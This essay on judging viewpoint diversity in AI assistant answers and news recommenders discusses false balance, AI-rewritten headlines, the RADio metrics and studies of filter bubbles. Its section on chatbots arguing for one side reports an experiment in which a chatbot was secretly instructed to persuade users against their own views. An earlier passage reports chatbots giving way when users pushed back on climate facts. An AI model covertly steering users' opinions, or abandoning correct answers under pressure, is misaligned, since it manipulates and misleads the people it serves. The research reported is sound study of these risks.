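Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether a rent cap is a good idea, and the answer gives only economists' forecast that it will reduce the number of flats to let. The answer would be better if it also included tenants' arguments about eviction, landlords' arguments about repairs and the proposal to subsidise building. People disagree about rent caps partly because they value different outcomes, and readers can't weigh considerations they haven't heard of.

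Suppose she asks how much rents rose last year. The national statistics office reports 8 per cent, and a landlords' blog claims that rents fell. If the answer presents this as a difference of opinion, the blog's claim raises the diversity score, just as the claim that the housing shortage is a hoax would, but the reader is worse off. This is false balance, which means treating a badly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one. An answer could mention the blog's claim without false balance by explaining that it was based on only 40 luxury flats.

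Forecasts fall between these cases. If nine careful studies of similar caps found that landlords withdrew flats and one found no effect, the answer should report both findings and how many studies support each. Giving them equal space would mislead the reader, as would omitting the tenth study. The assessor therefore has to classify each question before scoring the answer. She can expect a range of positions on what the country should do, a range weighted by the evidence on what is likely to happen, and the correct figure on what has already happened.

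Rules that demand neutrality can push assistants towards false balance. The German broadcaster ARD criticised Gemini for stating that slowing climate change requires cutting emissions rapidly to zero, and for attributing such statements to ARD's news programme without a link. ARD was right about the attribution, but an assistant that learned to treat every firm statement about the climate as editorial comment would present established science as one opinion among several.

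Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) described chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, which can subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026) reported that chatbots gave way on climate questions when users pushed back. An assessor can test for both problems by confidently denying a correct answer. If the assistant correctly said that rents rose last year but then calls the rise disputed, the assessor should record a loss of accuracy, even though the answer now contains more viewpoints.

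### Rewriting news for the other side

A wide range of viewpoints is of limited use if readers dismiss the ones they dislike, and some researchers hope that AI can make opposing views easier to accept. Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested this in *Can AI Debias the News?* by using OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite ten opinion headlines, each with a short description, from the left-leaning American channel MSNBC. They chose headlines that conservatives had trusted least in an earlier test.

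In the first experiment, the model only replaced charged words with milder ones, such as "criticism" for "attack". Feroz and Kunst showed 176 Republicans a random mixture of original and rewritten headlines. The new words did not significantly change how much participants trusted a headline, whether they thought it told the whole story, or how willing they were to consider its view.

In the second experiment the model could also rephrase whole sentences in a style meant to suit conservatives. For example, where one headline called a change to civil rights rules a licence to discriminate, the model described the change as "viewed as permitting" discrimination. This time the 176 conservatives trusted the rewritten headlines more and found them less biased. Across all participants, willingness to consider the article's view rose by 0.19 on a seven-point scale. The 172 liberals didn't react against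 the changes and trusted the new versions slightly more. The effects were strongest among people who had little trust in the media.

Feroz and Kunst then asked whether AI could have predicted these results. They had o3-mini answer the same questions in the role of each participant, given that person's age, gender, race and attitudes. The table shows the average change in conservatives' ratings on seven-point scales.

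| Rating | New words, real readers | New words, simulated readers | New framing, real readers | New framing, simulated readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |

The simulated readers responded clearly to the new words, which had no significant effect on real readers, and overreacted to the new framing. Five other OpenAI models made the same mistake about the new words. Three of the six models wrongly predicted that liberals would react against the new framing, and all six wrongly predicted that it would work best on people who identified strongly with their political side.

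The real gains were modest, and they may have come partly from a change in the message. The phrase "viewed as permitting discrimination" turns the writer's own accusation into an opinion that unnamed people hold. When other conservatives compared the two versions of each headline, they judged that a factual claim had changed 38 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for the word swaps. More readers may consider an opposing view if a model reframes it, but that view can be weaker than the one the writer expressed. A critical assessor would object most, since she wants conflicts to stay visible.

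An assessor can check for this by coding the problem, cause, judgement and remedy in both versions, as she would when comparing viewpoints in two newspapers. If the codes differ, the rewriting has replaced a viewpoint, not just made it easier to accept. An editor should also test new versions on people before adopting them. Feroz and Kunst paid the 179 recruits in their first experiment £1.50 each, about £270 in all. An editor who relied on simulated readers would have adopted word changes that had no effect.

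## Judging what reaches each reader and what it does

Participants in Feroz and Kunst's experiments saw opposing headlines because they were paid to look at them. Outside experiments, people choose what to read, often from options selected by software. Scores for articles, citations and answers measure what is available, so an assessor who wants to know what citizens learn has to look at what each of them encounters.

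### Varied supply, narrow diets

*Supplying and Viewing Diversity* (2004), a study of Dutch television by the media researcher Richard van der Wurff, distinguished the diversity of the programmes on offer from the diversity of the programmes people watched. Either can be higher than the other. If broadcasters divide their airtime equally among entertainment, news and documentaries, the effective number of programme types on offer is 3, but it is 1 for a viewer who watches only entertainment. If broadcasters instead give entertainment 70 per cent of the airtime, news 20 and documentaries 10, the effective number on offer falls to 1.9, but it is still 3 for a viewer who watches an hour of each every evening.

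Audience totals, like pooled citations, can make individual diets look more varied than they are. If a third of viewers watch only entertainment, a third only news and a third only documentaries, the effective number of program types is 3 for the audience as a whole but 1 for each viewer. An assessor should therefore report the spread of individual scores.

What a reader sees on a news site depends on what the software offers and what she picks from it. In *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) observed both in experiments with 1,786 Germans and 1,306 Americans. Each participant read five articles about migration, choosing them one at a time from lists of six. A like-minded recommender offered articles that people with similar politics had rated highly in an earlier survey. A balanced recommender took half its suggestions from those articles and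 half from articles that other political groups had rated highly. A control group chose from random lists.

Left-leaning Americans read an average of 4.5 articles endorsed by their own group when they used the like-minded recommender and 4.4 when they used the balanced one. For right-leaning Americans, the average fell from 4.8 to 2.0. The software, as well as readers' choices, may have contributed to the result for the left, because the balanced recommender also suggested articles similar to those a participant had already picked, which may have narrowed the lists again as people used it.

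A recommender also can't show readers what nobody has published. If no outlet has interviewed a tenant about the rent cap, changing the ranking won't show readers a tenant's view of it.

### Five measures for recommenders

Vrijenhoek and colleagues advised media companies to choose their own model of democracy, and in the same paper they proposed five measures of whether a recommender suits the chosen model. Each measure compares a reader's recommendations with her past reading, other readers' recommendations, or the pool of articles the software could have chosen.

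Calibration compares the recommendations with what the reader has read before. If 80 per cent of her past articles were about sport and 20 per cent about politics, a list with the same mix scores 0, and the score rises as the mixes diverge. Liberal democrats want a score near 0 because they assume that people know best what they need. Participatory democrats want the topics to differ from her usual ones, because citizens have to know about common problems, but they want the difficulty of the articles to match her ability. The measure therefore has separate scores for topic and complexity. The paper's summary table is easy to misread because "high" calibration there means a close match, and so a low score.

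Fragmentation compares the stories that different readers receive. Software groups articles about the same event, then works down two readers' lists. At each depth it calculates the share of stories the lists have in common so far, giving less weight to greater depths. If the weight halves at every step, two long lists that share only their top story get a fragmentation score of about 0.31. When the shared story is first in one list and fourth in the other, the score is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. Because the software groups articles by event, readers of five adapted versions of one report count as having seen the same story, even if each version kept different facts.

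Activation compares the strength of emotion in the recommended articles with that in the pool, on the assumption that emotional writing moves people to act. Software scores each article from very negative to very positive, and the measure ignores whether the emotion is positive or negative. This is a crude substitute for what participatory democrats want. A sentence telling tenants when to send evidence to a parliamentary committee would count as neutral, although it may do more to get them involved than an angry column, which can also make people turn away.

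Representation measures how far the mix of opinions in the recommendations is from a target mix. Participatory democrats set the target at each opinion's share of the pool of available articles, deliberative democrats give every opinion an equal share, and critical democrats invert the shares so that the least common opinions get the most space. A perfect match with the pool shows only that the recommendations represent what the site publishes, although Vrijenhoek and colleagues described it as representative of society. If a site has never run an article in favour of abolishing private letting, a recommender that never shows one can still score 0, a perfect match.

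Alternative voices compares the treatment of people from minority or marginalised groups with the treatment of everybody else:

Alternative voices = (minority mentions recommended ÷ minority mentions in pool) ÷ (other mentions recommended ÷ other mentions in pool)

Suppose the pool mentions minority members 200 times and other people 800 times, and the recommendations mention them 10 and 20 times. The score is 0.05 ÷ 0.025, or 2, which means a mention of a minority member is twice as likely to be recommended as a mention of someone else. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite meaning for scores above 1, but the formula is clear. Because the measure counts mentions, a report in which a minister complains about migrants raises the score as much as an interview with a migrant. Software also cannot reliably identify minority members, and guessing from names would misclassify many people.

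| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of topics | Close match | Loose match | No target | No target |
| Calibration of complexity | Close match | Close match | No target | No target |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Activation | No target | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | No target | As in the pool | Equal | Inverted |
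| Alternative voices | No target | Medium | No target | High |

A recommender that gives every reader the same three calm, balanced articles about the rent cap does well by the standards of deliberative democracy. It fails on calibration and fragmentation by liberal standards, and on activation by critical standards.

### RADio and the order of a list

The five measures had different scales, and only fragmentation considered the order of items in a list, although readers see the first item far more often than the tenth. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) redefined all five with a single formula. It weights each item by its rank, adds up the weights in each category to estimate that category's share of attention, and measures the distance between these shares and a benchmark.

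Suppose a reader gets four articles about the rent cap, three for side A and one for side B. One common weight is 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1), which gives the four places weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43, a total of 2.56. B then gets 17 per cent of the attention (0.43 ÷ 2.56) if its article comes last and 39 per cent (1 ÷ 2.56) if it comes first. An unweighted count would give B 25 per cent in both cases.

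The distance formula uses Shannon entropy, H:

Distance = √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q))

P is the set of benchmark shares, Q is the set of shares in the list, and M is the average of the two. The result runs from 0, when the two sets are identical, to 1, when they have no category in common. In the table, the benchmark is a pool of articles split evenly between A and B.

| Weight of each place | B's share when last (%) | B's share when first (%) | Distance when last | Distance when first |
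|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25 | 25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1) | 17 | 39 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1 ÷ rank | 12 | 48 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

By default, RADio weights each article by 1 ÷ its rank in the list, because people usually look at only a few of the many articles on a news site. With these weights, a list with three articles for one side and one for the other is almost perfectly balanced if the lone article comes first, since it gets 48 per cent of the total weight. Readers may not give it that share of their attention, but a site that records what people open can replace the assumed weights with its own figures.

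The distance doesn't show which way a list departs from the benchmark. Against a pool split evenly between A and B, a list that gives 88 per cent of the attention to A scores the same as one that gives 88 per cent to B. This is a serious problem for critical democrats, who want a high score on alternative voices, because a recommender that removed every minority speaker could also score highly. The older ratio showed the direction. An assessor who uses RADio should publish the shares beside the distance. The formula also treats any two parties as equally different, however close their policies are.

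The measure of alternative voices also uses a rough shortcut. The RADio software counts a person as a minority voice if it can't link the name to a Wikipedia page, so it would count an obscure landlord but not a famous campaigner for minority rights.

Chance adds to the distances. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues compared six recommenders on records of MSN News users from autumn 2019, the one that picked articles at random scored highest on every measure. Its distance from the pool on representation was 0.26, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for four recommenders that used neural networks to predict clicks. Taken literally, these scores put random lists closest to the critical ideal, a conclusion Vrijenhoek and colleagues rejected. A random choice favours no party, so its distance must come mostly from the small number of articles in each list. Random lists of the same length are therefore a better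 baseline for a recommender than 0.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *D-RDW*, used RADio to test a recommender that lets editors set targets. The software finds other people who clicked the same articles as a reader, collects what else those people read, and picks 20 of those articles that match the targets. In the test, 15 per cent of the list was to mention government parties, 15 per cent opposition parties, 15 per cent both, 15 per cent independent and foreign parties, and 40 per cent no party. Li and colleagues also set targets for positive and negative tone. They ran the software on records of 15,339 readers of the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*.

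| Recommender | Fragmentation | Distance from the pool on parties | Inequality among party categories (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neural models | 0.61–0.63 | 0.36–0.37 | 0.87–0.88 |
| The same models, re-ranked for diversity | 0.58–0.62 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.25–0.27 |
| D-RDW | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Random lists | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.87 |

The drop in the Gini coefficient is unsurprising, since the software was set to match a target mix whose own coefficient is 0.25. Re-ranking the neural models' lists worked just as well. D-RDW stands out for fragmentation because it gave different readers more of the same stories, as deliberative democrats want. The greater distance from the pool isn't a fault, since the editors deliberately chose targets that differed from the pool.

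D-RDW also predicted clicks about as well as the neural models, but that means little here because there was hardly any accuracy to lose. Given an article a reader clicked and one she didn't, all the models ranked them correctly only 55 or 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The lists were also never shown to readers. And a mention of a party is a weak sign of a viewpoint, since an article may mention the opposition only to mock it.

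Dattawad and colleagues tried to diversify interpretations instead of parties. Their recommender scores each article by how closely it resembles what a reader has clicked, then adds a second score for whether it has a similar frame. Giving the second score a negative weight moves articles with unfamiliar frames up the list. This increased exposure to frames readers had not previously clicked by up to 50 per cent, though the test again used records, not live readers.

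*Enhancing diversity in news recommendations increases click-through rates* (2026) describes a two-week test on a large, live news platform. Of three methods, the one that used a language model to choose articles with dissimilar texts made the lists more varied and led people to click on more of the recommendations. Readers in a follow-up study also found the recommendations more relevant. This is good evidence that a publisher can offer more variety without losing its audience. But texts can differ because one is about football and another about interest rates, so the result doesn't show that people welcome views they oppose.

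### Effects on knowledge, tolerance and attitudes

Supporters of diverse news expect it to make people better informed, more tolerant, and more willing to reconsider their opinions. These are separate effects, and a study that finds one may not find the others.

*Media Diversity Policies for the Public* followed Americans through five surveys during the 2008 presidential campaign. People who consumed a lot of both liberal and conservative material knew more about politics but took less part in it. This could count as a success under a liberal model of democracy and a failure under a participatory one. Participants chose their own news, so those who sought out both sides may have been different to begin with.

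Early experiments on attitudes disagreed. In a 2018 study, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Americans to spend a month following a Twitter account that reposted messages from the other side's politicians and commentators. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats did not change significantly. In 2021 Ro'ee Levy reported that getting people to see news from the other side on Facebook reduced their hostility towards the opposing party. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* compares the two results and notes that Levy used news outlets, which may explain part of the difference. A politician's attack on your party is more likely to provoke you than a news report from a paper you don't usually read. Backlash also seems to be less common than Bail's result suggested. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*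 reports few such effects even from extreme material.

Researchers working with Meta then ran much larger tests during the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues switched off the algorithm that ranked consenting users' Facebook and Instagram feeds, and found no effect on how far apart people's opinions were or how much they disliked the other side. Ludwig and colleagues pointed out that the unranked feed also contained more untrustworthy content, which might have cancelled out a benefit from its greater variety. A companion study led by Brendan Nyhan tested filter bubbles more directly by cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third for more than 23,000 Facebook users. It also found no measurable effect on polarization. Both studies took place during a campaign, when most people's opinions were already firm.

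Ludwig and colleagues' experiments found small effects that depended on the reader. In both countries, the like-minded recommender made moderate people's opinions on migration more extreme than random lists did. For someone exactly in the political centre, the published coefficients imply an increase of about 0.13 points in Germany and 0.14 in the United States, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The like-minded recommender had no significant effect on dislike of other parties.

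The balanced recommender had the opposite pattern. It did not change opinions on migration compared with random lists, but in Germany it reduced moderates' dislike of other parties. The published coefficient is a reduction of 7 points on a 100-point scale, but that applies to a political extremity score of 0, and the extremity scale runs from 1 to 6. The reduction is about 5.5 points for someone in the centre and shrinks by about 1.6 points with each step towards the extremes. For the most extreme people, the balanced lists increased dislike by a little over 2 points. The American results were in the same direction but were not significant. Ludwig and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after showing participants five articles on one subject, with the outlets' names removed.

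Other tests with readers had similarly modest results. Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, built a news app and found that people rated diverse recommendations about as useful as ones fitted to their preferences. Diverse recommendations were also associated with more tolerance of opposing views. *It ain't easy* (2025) tested two of the five measures on 715 people in a single session, varying the amount of activating language and the share of alternative voices. The changes had at best very small effects on support for policies, tolerance and political participation, and the most diverse versions may also have made readers less satisfied.

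So a publisher that says its balanced recommender will heal a divided country is promising more than the evidence supports. But the case for diverse news doesn't rest only on such effects. Under the deliberative model, a tenant affected by the rent cap has a claim to be heard even if no landlord changes his mind. And a voter who has learned about the opposition's plan is better placed to choose, even if she votes as before.

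### When a chatbot argues for one side

If varied news changes people only slightly, perhaps one-sided news does too. The question is especially important for AI assistants, because one company can change the instructions behind millions of conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version secretly instructed to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their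 view.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The 1 point is itself uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one.

One reason for the gap is that the covert arguments rarely reached participants. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the participants in that group had seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to the daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. Rarity doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the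 arguments. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is easy to ignore, and a typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

Participants who got covert persuasion were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could use stronger methods, such as training the model to persuade, but users might then be more likely to notice. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have fixed opinions, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. A covert campaign on abortion or immigration would therefore probably achieve even less. On the other hand, 1 point can decide a close election, and participants knew they were in a study.

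The open conversation is also the most effective exposure to an opposing view described in this section. It changed people's attitudes far more than any balanced list of articles, probably because it answered each person's own objections at length. But it moved opponents of basic income towards the policy and supporters away from it, depending only on which side the researchers had assigned. A deliberative democrat wants people to change their minds for good reasons, and a change in attitude alone doesn't show that they did. The change may also fade. In an earlier trial by Velez and colleagues, a conversation favourable to social media shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

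An assessor with limited time should therefore start with questions on which people openly ask an assistant about politics. Someone who asks whether to support the rent cap will read a one-sided answer with full attention, but probably won't pay as much attention to a political remark in a reply about mortgages. Such questions are a small part of use, and Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that put elections or voting in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its assistant, Claude, in late September 2026. The assessor can also detect covert persuasion from outside, since it has to appear in what the assistant writes. She could ask the assistant the same everyday questions every week and look for a subject that has begun to come up unprompted.

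### A common agenda and the right to choose

If editors give everyone the same stories, fragmentation falls, but each reader has less control over what she reads. Liberal democrats mostly defend that control, while participatory and deliberative democrats put the common agenda first. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) describes another possibility, a recommender that turns people into expert citizens by giving them extensive information about a few subjects. Their lists would be narrow and fragmented, but those who had followed rents for years could usefully inform a parliamentary committee on housing.

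A common compromise is to have editors choose the top stories for everyone and let software fill the rest of the list for each reader. Under RADio's weight of 1 ÷ rank, the first three of ten places receive 63 per cent of the attention. A site could therefore truthfully say that readers' interests determine seven places in ten, while its editors control most of what people notice. This should reassure people who worry about fragmentation, because even a few shared stories can give readers a common agenda, but it also means that a personalised list offers readers less autonomy than it seems to.

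Diverse recommendations can also require more information about the reader than ordinary ones. To show her an argument she hasn't met, software needs data on which ones she has, and Ludwig and colleagues' recommenders needed data on whether readers were on the left or the right. A liberal democrat will object to a news site that records its readers' politics, even for a good cause. A site could avoid the problem by showing everybody the same articles in a section headed "A different perspective", which Vrijenhoek and colleagues give as an example of how a large site might serve critical aims.

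To judge how a site handles choice, an assessor needs to know what it offered readers, what they read and whether they could change the settings. Suppose a site publishes an interview with a tenant about the rent cap. It shows the interview to 60 per cent of its readers, and 12 per cent open it. A liberal democrat would respect the choice of those who saw the headline and scrolled past, but the other 40 per cent had no chance to choose. If most of them usually click on house prices, the software has used their past clicks to filter out a story about tenants without asking them.
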